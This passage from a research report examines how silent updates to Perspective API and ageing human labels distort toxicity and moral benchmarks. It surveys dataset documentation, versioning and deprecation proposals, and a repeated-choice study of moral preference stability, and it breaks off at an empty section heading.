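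Part of this fall would have happened even if the new version had been as strict as the old one, because the sentences had been selected using the old version. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 web sentences are toxic, and that a tool flags all of them plus 99 harmless ones. A researcher keeps the 199 flagged sentences. A later version also catches the 100 toxic sentences and makes 99 mistakes, but its mistakes fall at random among the harmless sentences. It still flags 199 of the full 10,000, but only about 101 of the 199 that the researcher kept, a drop of 49%.

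This effect can't explain everything. Scores also fell for the texts that language models wrote in response to the prompts, and nobody had picked those texts by score. For each prompt, a model writes 25 continuations, and the "expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. In Pozzobon's summary of the study (2023), this measure fell from 0.75 to 0.62 for the same GPT-3 text on toxic prompts. So Perspective did score more leniently in 2023 than in 2020. The published figures don't show how much of the 46% comes from this change and how much from the way the sentences were picked.

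### Why the fall is not norm drift

These scores can't show norm drift, because no people judged the texts at either date. Readers could easily take them as a sign that society had become more tolerant, and Pozzobon and colleagues come close to inviting that reading by opening their abstract with the point that perceptions of toxicity evolve.

The largest score changes appear to be corrections of the tool's errors rather than changes since 2020 in what people find offensive. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for several prompts about internet-connected devices fell almost as far. The largest increases were for swear words in unusual spellings or compounds, which the old version had apparently failed to recognise.

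These are the extreme cases, and the other 10,000 may differ. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common among prompts that lost the toxic label, which fits a known fault. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users found false alarms on comments that merely named an identity, and that an audit traced these to the training data, where most comments with such words were labelled toxic. Correcting this would lower many scores even if what people find acceptable had not changed.

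The speed of the change is also evidence against norm drift, since public opinion rarely moves far in a few months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, only a few months after its results appeared. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

The cause remains unknown. Lees and colleagues describe a new model that went live in December 2021, but only for ten languages that the service had not covered before. They planned to move the other languages, including English, to the new design over time. Jigsaw may have moved English before February 2023, or it may have retrained the old English model. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the change. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for updates but said it could not announce every one.

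### The HELM ranking

Changes in Perspective API matter less if they affect every language model equally. To check whether they did, Pozzobon and colleagues used HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models as they appear. HELM had published toxicity results for 37 models, each scored around the time it was added. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored outputs together.

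HELM's main toxicity measure is the "toxic fraction", the share of a model's outputs that score above 0.5. Pozzobon and colleagues report that, on toxic prompts, this value changed for 13 models and 24 ranks changed. Their full table shows changes for 15 models, though seven of those changes were only 0.001. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved most, from 35th to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic. The values for recently added models did not change, as one would expect if the tool had changed between the earlier and later additions.

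The models' toxic fractions were so close that a small change could move a model twelve places. The proportions in the table are consistent with a sample of 223 toxic prompts and five outputs per prompt, or 1,115 outputs per model. For text-curie-001, the toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090, or from 119 flagged outputs to 100. A model from Anthropic went from 104 flagged outputs to 106 and dropped from 26th place to 31st, partly because others passed it. With so few prompts, a fresh sample could have reordered the middle of the list just as much. The paper reports an average change in toxic fraction of 0.018, but the average in its table is about 0.002.

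The rescoring therefore shows that nobody should have relied on small gaps in this ranking, and that a silent update was one more reason not to. The models at the top barely moved. Most of them came from Cohere, whose researchers wrote the study.

### Old prompt scores with new output scores

Many teams scored their models' outputs with the current version of Perspective but kept the 2020 scores that divided the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. This makes models look less toxic than they would if the same version had scored both.

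With all scores as published, text-curie-001's toxic fraction on toxic prompts in HELM was 0.107. Rescoring only the outputs lowered it to 0.090, while rescoring the prompts as well raised it to 0.128. The same outputs can therefore make the model look 16% less toxic than first reported or 20% more, depending on whether the prompts are rescored too.

The 2023 version still scored only about 116 of the 223 prompts as toxic. It flagged about 74 of the model's 580 outputs for those prompts, or 13%. The other 107 or so prompts were mild, like the one about arthropods, and it flagged about 26 of their 535 outputs, or 5%. Keeping the old prompt scores combines the two groups and gives a toxic fraction of 9%. The toxic fraction rose for all 37 models when the prompts were rescored as well as the outputs.

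Comparisons between papers have a similar problem. If a team scores the outputs of its new toxicity-reduction method today but copies its rivals' results from older papers, the new method seems better even if it does nothing, because scores fell over time. UDDIA's published comparison used rival results from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything at once, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had at publication.

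### Dates, rescoring and a control set

Pozzobon and colleagues ask providers to number their versions and announce changes. Whatever the provider does, they also ask researchers to publish the date of every score along with the outputs, so that others can rescore the outputs. They recommend that anyone comparing a new method with an old one rescore the old outputs and assume that results without published outputs are out of date.

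For benchmarks that keep growing, they propose a control set, a fixed group of texts that the maintainers rescore each time they add a model. If the control set's scores have changed, the maintainers rescore every earlier model. If they can't rescore a model, they mark its old result as outdated or remove it.

Suppose a benchmark's maintainers scored models A and B in January, along with six control texts. In June they want to add model C, so they first rescore the six texts.

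| Control text | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Texts 3 and 4 have swapped verdicts, so the tool has changed. The summary figures don't show this, because the average is 0.49 in both months and three of the six texts score above 0.5 in both. The maintainers should compare the scores text by text, which is stricter than the rule Pozzobon and colleagues give. The maintainers now rescore the 1,000 stored outputs of each earlier model.

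| Model | Flagged when added | Flagged in June |
|---|---|---|
| A (January) | 100 | 70 |
| B (January) | 90 | 85 |
| C (June) | 80 | 80 |

Without the control set, C would have entered the ranking as the least toxic model and A would have stayed last, but A ranks first when the same version of the tool scores every model.

Maintainers who compare only verdicts need a large control set. The update that moved text-curie-001 by twelve places changed the verdict on at least 19 of its 1,115 outputs, or 1.7%. At that rate, a control set of 50 texts has a 42% chance of containing no changed verdicts, and one of 200 texts has a 3% chance. Comparing exact scores requires far fewer texts, because retraining usually shifts most scores a little, but it works only if the tool gives the same text the same score every time. Language models used as judges, such as Claude Haiku in Yue and Vance's study,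 often don't, so maintainers would have to run the control set several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

A control set also shows only that the tool changed, not which version was right. Judging which was right requires dated human labels for the control texts. If a comparable group of people labels the texts again a year later and gives the same answers, but the tool's scores have moved, the change is in the tool rather than the norm.

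### The closure and the archive

All of these remedies require access to Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the last day of service at December 31, 2026. It cites advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool, and offers no help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues still gave the same date when they revised their paper in late August. A team that wants to compare stored outputs on one version of Perspective has to score them before then.

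Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective 6.2 million records from 77 public datasets and got scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages that the service does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. They published the scores and an identifier for each record, but not the texts, which readers have to get from the original datasets. Because Perspective's version was never visible, they labeled each score with the time of its query instead.

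RealToxicityPrompts is in the archive, so its texts now have Perspective scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Researchers can check whether the scores kept falling after 2023, and developers of a new classifier can see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But they can't recover the 2020 version, or get a Perspective score for a sentence that nobody had submitted by the closing date.

Recording when texts were scored also identifies the model less precisely than recording its version number would. The scoring took more than three months, and Jigsaw could have updated the model during that period without telling anyone. The archive allows a partial check because it includes two German-language datasets twice, Hartmann and colleagues having scored separate public copies of each. If they scored the copies on different days, any difference between the scores of identical texts would reveal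 an update.

### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to own the next tool, and list ten requirements for it. Four concern versions, audits and upkeep:

- **Reproducibility.** Record the model, dataset and metric behind every result, and give each release a version that others can cite.
- **Transparency.** Open the model's weights, its training data and the labelling instructions to outside inspection, along with information about who the annotators were.
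- **Accountability.** Have people other than the maintainers audit the tool continuously, and publish both the findings and the repairs.
- **Sustainability.** Spread the funding over several institutions, so that one of them can leave without ending the service.

Under the other six, a tool should state what it measures, account for context, reflect disagreement among people in its scores, report its accuracy for each language, stay independent of the companies and models it evaluates, and define toxicity with the communities affected.

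Version numbers are the easiest of these to supply. As early as 2016, ORES, Wikimedia's service for scoring edits to Wikipedia, returned a version number with every score. Wikimedia's *new models coming to ores notes* (2016) warned users that the same edit would get a different probability of being damaging under version 0.1.2 than under 0.1.1. The last digit went up after ordinary retraining, and the middle one when the team changed its modelling strategy. Google offers versions in other products. Google Cloud's *Version history* records that its text-moderation software gained a field for the model version in July 2024. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists numbered, dated releases of a security filter, the latest from November 2026, and users can choose which release to use.

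OpenAI's free moderation service could replace Perspective, but it is available under a name that always points to the latest model, so it could change in the same way. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can keep a copy of its weights, but it was trained on Jigsaw's public data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Users of classifiers that apply a written policy would also have to record the policy's version. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures.

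However, none of Hartmann and colleagues' ten requirements covers the dates of the human labels. A classifier could have a version number, open weights and secure funding even if all its labels came from 2017. Auditors would find this problem only if they asked people to judge texts afresh, which the audit requirement doesn't oblige them to do. Hartmann and colleagues do note that such a tool needs rechecking as language changes and that research grants are too short to pay for this, but they haven't estimated the cost.

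### Updating or freezing

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain. People invent new insults and disguise old ones, and a model from 2017 would miss many of them. Lees and colleagues tested the effect of disguises by replacing letters in English comments with look-alikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". Every model got worse as more letters were replaced, but their new one did better than the Perspective model then in service. After extra training on hateful messages that use emoji, the new model classified 90.8% of a separate test set correctly, compared with 87.9% for the best earlier system. Without retraining, Perspective would also have kept flagging harmless mentions of arthropods and a football club. The newest version is nearly always the best one for a moderator deciding today whether to hide a comment.

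A researcher comparing two language models needs to use the same version of Perspective for both, even if it is a little out of date. Freezing the version is less helpful for measuring whether a website has become more toxic. Suppose the old version flags 10% of the site's comments from 2020 and 7% of those from 2026, because it misses newer insults. The new version flags 6% of the 2020 comments, because it makes fewer false alarms, and 9% of the 2026 comments. Toxicity falls according to the old version and rises by half according to the new one. Comparing the old version's result for 2020 with the new version's result for 2026 would show a slight fall, from 10% to 9%. Only someone who can run both versions on both sets of comments will notice the disagreement and know to have people read a sample.

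Jigsaw had strong reasons to update its model, but they do not justify doing so silently. It could have made the newest model the default, put a version number on each score, and kept a few old versions available for research. Running and maintaining old versions costs money, which a free service has little reason to spend. If Jigsaw published the weights of retired models, the people who wanted to use them would bear that cost instead. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw for the model versions in each language, the labelling instructions and the remaining score data, citing Meta's handover of Dynabench as a precedent. If Jigsaw releases the old versions, researchers could repeat the scoring done in 2020 and find out which changes came from the model.

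## Dating, versioning and retiring benchmarks: the deprecation proposals

Two well-known 2018 proposals for documenting datasets cover almost everything about how people make and keep a dataset, but not the dates of the human labels. Hartmann and colleagues' requirements also leave out these dates.

### Datasheets and data statements

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that datasets come with a document like the sheet that lists an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. Creators answer questions about each stage of a dataset's life, from why they made it to how it will be maintained. They state when they collected the data and whether it was created at the same time, since a recent web crawl may gather old news articles. The questions about labelling cover whether anyone labelled the data, whether the raw version survives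 and whether the software is available, but not when the labelling took place. A complete datasheet could therefore state when someone wrote an online comment and when researchers downloaded it, but omit when someone made the judgement that a model learns from.

In answering a datasheet's questions about upkeep, creators say whether they will correct labelling errors, how often, and who will do it. They also say whether older versions will stay available and, if not, how users will learn that a version is obsolete. Creators answer before release, so their answers are promises that a datasheet cannot enforce. Gebru and colleagues concede that the format may cause problems for datasets that change constantly. For datasets that change rarely, they recommend a new datasheet with each version.

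*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a similar form for language data, with fields for who wrote the text, who labelled it, and the "time and place" of the writing. One worked example covers about 19,000 tweets from April 2013 to December 2015, labelled for hate speech. The labels came from 1,065 crowd workers and from 16 people chosen for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism combines with racism and other prejudices. Bender and Friedman give these 16 people's age range, ethnicities, native languages and income classes, but no labelling date. Many of the tweets concern sexism, so a user might want to know whether they were labelled before the #MeToo movement of late 2017. They were, but a user has to work that out from the publication dates of the papers that introduced the dataset, both from 2016.

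The current form does include the date. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, tell creators to give "the dates when the annotations were produced", because the names and definitions of demographic categories change and a reader needs the date to understand a description of the annotators. They don't mention that the judgements themselves might go out of date. One range of dates for the whole dataset is enough for their purpose, but it is not much help with a collection that grew over five years, because a user can't tell the oldest labels from the newest.

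McMillan-Major and Bender also advise creators to number each version of a dataset and write a new statement for it. Google Research's *versioning and changes* likewise recommends creating a separate "data card" (Google's format for such documents) for each version and planning what happens to older versions and their cards.

### A dated record for one moral label

A moral benchmark needs dates for individual labels. The record below is for an invented item, "posting a photo of a friend's child online without asking the parents".

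| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text date | June 2014 | What did the words mean when someone wrote them? |
| Label date | March 12, 2019 | How old is the judgement? |
| Instruction version | 2.1, "Is this action morally wrong?" | Would a new group be answering the same question? |
| Rater group | Online panel of adults aged 25 to 60 | Whom should a researcher recruit for a fair comparison? |
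| Country | United Kingdom | Whose norms does the label record? |
| Individual votes | Wrong, not wrong, not wrong, wrong, not wrong | How close was the decision? |

Many datasets keep only the final label, here "not wrong". The votes matter because a small panel can reverse a close decision by chance. If a constant 60% of the people the panel is drawn from think the action acceptable, two separate panels of five will reach different majority verdicts 43% of the time. If the share is 90%, they will differ less than 2% of the time. A new label on an item that first split three to two is therefore weak evidence that the norm has changed. A switch from five votes one way to five the other is strong evidence that something has changed.

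A maintainer who has the item relabelled should add a second record under the same item number and leave the first in place. Overwriting the first would destroy the only evidence that the label had changed.

The record has to omit some useful information. McMillan-Major and Bender advise against attaching demographic details to individual annotators, because a reader might identify the annotators. The sample record therefore describes the panel and lists the votes anonymously, so outsiders can't check whether the two people who voted "wrong" were the oldest. Age could matter a good deal, since Gallup found large differences between age groups. The maintainer could keep the details private and publish totals by age group across many items.

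Recording the date takes almost no work. Labelling software usually logs when each answer arrives, and the team only has to keep that column when it publishes the file. Gebru and colleagues don't want anyone to automate datasheets, because they hope that writing one will make creators think about their work. That is a good reason to write the section on a dataset's purpose by hand. But recording a timestamp takes no reflection, and software will do it more accurately than a researcher trying to remember the date two years later.

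### Withdrawing a dataset

A date shows that a label is old, but someone still has to decide whether it is too old to use. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) examines how creators withdrew all or part of six well-known image and video datasets. Three disappeared from their websites with no explanation there. Only the creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, in April 2019. Within two months someone had uploaded it to a file-sharing site, and researchers later used its images in hundreds of papers.

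Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a deprecation report with six parts:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and its likely effects
- a plan for carrying it out, including which derived datasets it affects
- a way to appeal
- a timetable
- rules for access afterwards
- a check by conferences that new papers don't use the data

In one example, a fictional lab withdraws a dataset of six million photographs of faces. Users have 30 days to appeal, and the lab answers within 15. It keeps a private copy for researchers studying how the dataset has affected systems already in use.

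The deprecation report must be easy to find. Luccioni and colleagues suggest giving every dataset a digital object identifier, the kind of permanent reference that journals use for articles. They cite research showing that only about 3% of computer vision datasets had one. The identifier never changes, but the information attached to it can, so someone who follows an old reference would find the deprecation report in place of the data. Luccioni and colleagues also want a major conference or professional body to keep a central list of withdrawn datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) assigns some of this work to the sites that host data, which could issue a new version number whenever a file changes.

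Most of the six withdrawals followed complaints about privacy, consent or offensive content, but Luccioni and colleagues also count age as a reason for withdrawal. Their example is WordNet, a database of English words and their relations dating from the 1980s that has an entry for "washwoman" but none for "smartphone". They would reserve the existing version for historical research and build a newer one for present-day systems. The same approach would suit moral benchmarks. An answer key from 2020 may be a poor guide to what people accept in 2026, but it remains a good record of what its labellers thought in 2020, and deleting it would make later change impossible to measure.

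### The offensive categories in ImageNet

Dataset creators have retired labels on moral grounds on a large scale at least once. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, released in 2009, that researchers used for years to train and rank image classifiers. It took its category names from WordNet, and 2,832 of them were for people. In 2019 Kate Crawford, later a co-author of the deprecation framework, and the artist Trevor Paglen published a critique of these categories. According to Luccioni and colleagues, ImageNet's creators then judged 1,593 of the names, or 56%, potentially offensive and removed more than 600,000 images filed under them. The creators considered only 158 of the other 1,239 categories visual, meaning that a photograph could show whether someone belonged in them.

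This is weak evidence of norm drift. Many of the names were already insults in 2009, and the main change was that critics examined them and the creators responded. Some names may have become less acceptable in those ten years, but nobody collected ratings in 2009 to compare with the later ones.

ImageNet's creators also had an easier task than the maintainer of a moral benchmark would, because they could delete a category without deciding what the right label was. Deleting every disputed item from a moral test would remove the items on which norms had changed, and the shortened test could no longer measure whether a model reflected those changes. Removing categories from ImageNet also did little harm to comparisons between models, because the 1,000 categories researchers use to rank models include only three kinds of people. Even so, Luccioni and colleagues report that uncensored copies of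 ImageNet remain in circulation.

### Seven reasons to retire a benchmark

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) adapted the framework to tests of AI models. Full deprecation means nobody should use the benchmark to evaluate current or future models. Partial deprecation, or upgrading, keeps the sound items and repairs or drops the rest. They list seven criteria for deprecation and, for five of them, say which response usually fits.

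| Criterion | Problem | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the maximum | Not stated |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test items | Partial |
| Statistical bias | A model can score well by giving the commonest answer | Partial |
| Annotation errors | Too many labels are wrong | Partial or full, depending on how many |
| Task obsolescence | The task is solved or no longer relevant | Full |
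| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies in ways that no longer make sense | Full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Not stated |

The process has three steps. Maintainers first assess the benchmark by regularly checking its scores, published criticism and the views of the communities that use it or helped make it. If they decide to act, they write a report that gives the evidence, names the affected version, recommends a replacement and explains how to interpret past results. They then notify users through the channels where they first announced the benchmark, and write directly to those whose evaluations may no longer be valid.

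Some benchmarks have no maintainers left, so San Joaquin and colleagues would also let government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups publish lists of deprecated benchmarks. Developers could appeal to a named contact within a set period, and independent experts would review the case. Developers could also propose partial rather than full deprecation. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety institute lists a flawed chemistry benchmark, the research group that built it appeals and repairs it, and the institute directs readers to the new version.

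Their most detailed proposal would give this job to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The office would list deprecated tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and notify national authorities. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a deadline.

The proposal would work less well for moral tests. An appeal about a chemistry test depends on facts, such as whether the questions had leaked. The office could retire a moral label only by ruling that Europeans no longer hold a certain view, or that they hold it but a model should not follow it. Governments have an interest in such rulings. The office could avoid most of this danger by requiring developers to publish label dates, votes and the results of any re-collection, and leaving the choice of labels to others.

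### Semantic drift without a threshold

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any criterion. They want precedents to build up over time, as in case law. That is reasonable for contamination or annotation errors, which researchers have measured many times, but a maintainer dealing with semantic drift has hardly any precedents and no usual response to follow.

The criterion from San Joaquin and colleagues also groups changes in language with changes in "social conventions", although the two need different repairs. If "gammon" has become an insult, a maintainer can replace it with "ham" and keep the old label. If people have changed their minds about the action an item describes, rewording the item won't help, and the label has to change.

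Treating stale labels as annotation errors would produce the same corrected answer key but mislead readers about past results. Scores based on an annotation error were wrong from the start, while scores based on a label that later went stale were right when they appeared and still show how far the models agreed with people at that time. In their sample report on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, San Joaquin and colleagues declare old results no longer valid for comparison. That is fair for a test in which reviewers had rejected 68.3% of the samples they examined, but a moral benchmark's old results could remain valid for the time when they appeared.

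The known error rates also don't help set a limit for retiring a benchmark. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a finding that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, but they do not call for its retirement. A moral test with 6% of its labels out of date would seem no worse than MMLU.

A test can tolerate fewer stale labels when people use it to detect smaller differences between models. Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible answers each, and model A leads model B by two points, or 20 items. If the right answer then reverses on 11 items where A gave the old answer and B the new one, A loses 11 correct answers and B gains 11, so B now leads by two items. In this worst case, 1.1% of the labels are enough to reverse the ranking. If A had led by 15 points, 76 labels would have had to change. Maintainers could relabel or retire a benchmark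 once the number of stale labels exceeds half the smallest lead, in items, that its users treat as meaningful.

### Version numbers in practice

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that many developers use to run benchmarks. It prints a version number for each task beside the score, and the maintainers raise the number when they change a prompt or scoring rule in a way that affects results. The tasks include all five parts of ETHICS. The program usually downloads the test items from another website, so if someone changed the labels there, the task would keep its old version number until a maintainer noticed.

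MLCommons, the consortium that took over Dynabench, numbers the releases of AILuminate, which measures how often chatbots give hazardous answers. San Joaquin and colleagues cite version 1.0 in support of version control. AILuminate's scores depend on the prompts, the written standard that defines a violation, and the models that apply this standard to the answers, so a version number is useful only if it changes whenever any of the three does.

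*DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of questions about Russian news that gives each new set of questions a version number, such as 1.11.0 after 1.10.0. Every result on the leaderboard belongs to one release. Users can also view results combined across recent releases, which is convenient but makes it harder to tell whether a score changed because of the system or the questions.

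Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, recommend reporting scores on old and new questions separately. Their benchmark tests whether a model repeats a false answer planted in a text it is given. It has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. When newer models appear, they advise researchers to rerun a fixed cohort of old questions and add a cohort of new ones. Replacing the old questions would change the period covered and the difficulty at the same time.

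Their own results show that a combined score can hide opposite effects on older and newer events. With an instruction to check the text but also to base its answers on it, DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer more often on the older events, by 6.9 percentage points, and less often on the newer ones, by 4.4. Pooling the two cohorts would have shown a rise of about one point.

A moral benchmark needs one more score than FutureBench does. Lai and Huang can rerun old questions with the old answers because facts such as whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020 do not change. In a moral test, the right answer to an old item may have changed. Maintainers should therefore report separate scores for the old items with their old labels, the old items with new labels, and the new items. The difference between the first two scores comes from the labels. A difference between the second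 and third comes from the choice of items, provided that the same group labelled both sets at the same time.

### From 90% to 86% with the same answers

Suppose a model scored 90% on a moral test of 1,000 two-answer items in 2021, and the researchers stored its answers. In 2026 the maintainers ask a comparable group to relabel the items using the same instructions, and 60 labels change. The model's stored answers matched the old label on 50 of those items and match the new label on the other 10. It loses 50 correct answers and gains 10, so its score falls to 86% entirely because the labels changed.

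The maintainers then test a newer model, which scores 88% under the new labels.

| | Old labels | New labels | The 940 unchanged items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from 2021 | 90% | 86% | 90.4% |
| Model from 2026 | 86% | 88% | 89.4% |

Under the new labels, the newer model scores 88%, two points more than the older model. But the older model's score published in 2021, under the old labels, was 90%, and anyone who compares 88% with that figure will conclude that models have got worse. The newer model's lead comes entirely from the 60 items whose labels changed, where it matches 40 of the new labels and the older model matches 10. On the 940 items whose labels stayed the same, it is one point behind.

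Whether this counts as moral progress in the models depends on why the 60 labels changed. Some would have changed even if norms had not, because annotators sometimes answer differently when asked again or because a different panel of five voted on a close question. If the maintainers stored the votes, they can exclude the labels decided by close votes and check whether the newer model still leads.

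All of this requires stored answers, which most researchers discard once they have calculated the score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for researchers to publish them routinely. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Each answer can have several scores, so a maintainer could add a score under new labels and keep the old one. The control set that Pozzobon and colleagues proposed for Perspective also relies on stored answers.

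### Comparability, validity and who pays

Frozen labels let researchers compare a model from 2021 with one from 2026, but as the labels age, the scores increasingly measure agreement with past views. Fresh labels show how well a model matches people today, but the new scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Keeping both answer keys solves most of this problem for a test. Developers deciding whether to release a model should use the new key, while the old one remains available to historians of the field.

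Private test items make the choice harder. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) keeps the items of its language test secret so that models can't train on them. This is workable partly because educated speakers of the chosen languages broadly agree about what is grammatical. People often disagree on moral questions, and if the items are secret, outsiders can't check whether the labels still hold. Maintainers could release the items and votes from each retired version, so that outsiders could check those labels later without seeing the current test.

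The people who decide whether to update a benchmark are seldom the ones harmed by stale labels, such as people whose comments a classifier removes or who get advice that follows an outdated norm. Maintainers, often academics whose grants have ended, have to find the money for new labels. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little reason to help, since retiring a benchmark on which their models do well would invalidate earlier claims and complicate their publicity. Researchers also get used to a familiar test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, yet it was still widely used after 2024.

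Relabelling a test costs little. At an assumed 20 cents a vote, five new votes on each of 1,000 items would cost $1,000, while relabelling the roughly 2 million comments in the Civil Comments data the same way would cost $2 million. San Joaquin and colleagues note another advantage of benchmarks, that developers can run a revised test on existing models immediately. Revised training data has no effect on a model until someone also pays to retrain it.

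## The kidney-allocation study: asking the same people again

When a maintainer has old items relabelled, some labels will change simply because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking the same people again after a few days or weeks, too soon for a society's norms to have changed much. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

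### Sixty choices in each session

In each session, members of the public saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients, described by eight facts: child dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Most pairs were random combinations, but six returned twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' sides of the screen so that people would not recognise these pairs.

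The six repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In one easy pair, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but B did better on the other seven facts. In a harder one, A drank less and had no convictions, while B had three children to support and a healthier weight. In the two pairs with the most trade-offs, four facts favoured A and four favoured B.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions. Only 132 finished all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, so three sessions took roughly four days and five took just over eight, though the schedule allowed up to two weeks.

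### Response stability

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match the answer they gave most often. For person i and pair S:

RS(S; i) = (times i gave their commoner answer to S) / (times i saw S)

Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. The lowest possible stability is 0.5.

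Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs and was lowest on the two easy ones. These figures are lower than retest disagreement, the chance that two answers from the same person differ. If someone chooses A eight times and B twice, those choices form 45 possible pairs of answers, and the two answers differ in 16 of them (36%). By the same arithmetic, the study's averages imply a retest disagreement of roughly 7% to 14% on the most stable pair and 22% to 38% on the least stable, depending on how evenly the instability was spread among participants.

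A person's answers can change even if their values don't. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 1 picks the higher-scoring patient only 73% of the time, so if asked twice, they will give different answers 39% of the time. Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's scores from the pairs that were not repeated, and found that people changed their answers more when the two scores were close. People who considered more of the facts also gave less stable answers.

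Carelessness is probably not the main reason people changed their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study of the same kind, found that people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice, compared with 6 seconds over those that matched it. Instability was at most 1% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% on the three disputed pairs in the larger of the study's two experiments.

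### Model stability

Repeated pairs cover only six decisions. To see whether people's general way of deciding had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between the two models, corrected for chance:

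MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. Identical models have a model stability of 1. If two models agree on 8,500 of the 10,000 pairs and would agree on 5,000 by chance, their model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.7.

Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = −0.12). The paper's text mistakenly calls this correlation positive. With this many comparisons, the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the time gap explains very little of the variation in model stability.

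Much of the disagreement between session models comes from fitting them to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured this with an invented decision-maker who applied one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to this decision-maker's answers from different sessions still agreed on only 88% to 90% of pairs on average. For real people the average was 80% to 85%, so only about five to nine points of the disagreement came from the people themselves. Keswani and colleagues report no such baseline for the larger study.

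### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 people at the median of each measure. They also used an entropy score to measure how widely each fitted model spread its weight over the eight facts. The score is 0 if one fact has all the weight and about 2.08 if all eight have equal weight.

| Group | People | Pattern over the sessions | Explanations offered |
|---|---|---|---|
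| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on the most important one | Fatigue, or learning what matters most to them |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Started with more facts and also narrowed down | Fatigue, or learning what matters most to them |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change | Preferences not yet formed, or careful weighing of each case |
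| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their weights | Preferences not yet formed, separate judgement of each case, or partly random answers |

The evidence for narrowing down is a modest fall in entropy across sessions, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19 in the two groups with stable answers. For changing weights, Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift" in the least stable group. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because model shift is a running total of squared changes, which cannot fall, and noise in the fitted weights adds to it.

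The grouping also has problems. A median split puts about half the sample in the unstable category, however consistent people are. The score that separates stable from unstable models adds up four comparisons between successive sessions, but 272 of the 404 people skipped at least one session. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who left early would tend to be put in the groups with unstable models.

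### Errors in predicting people's choices

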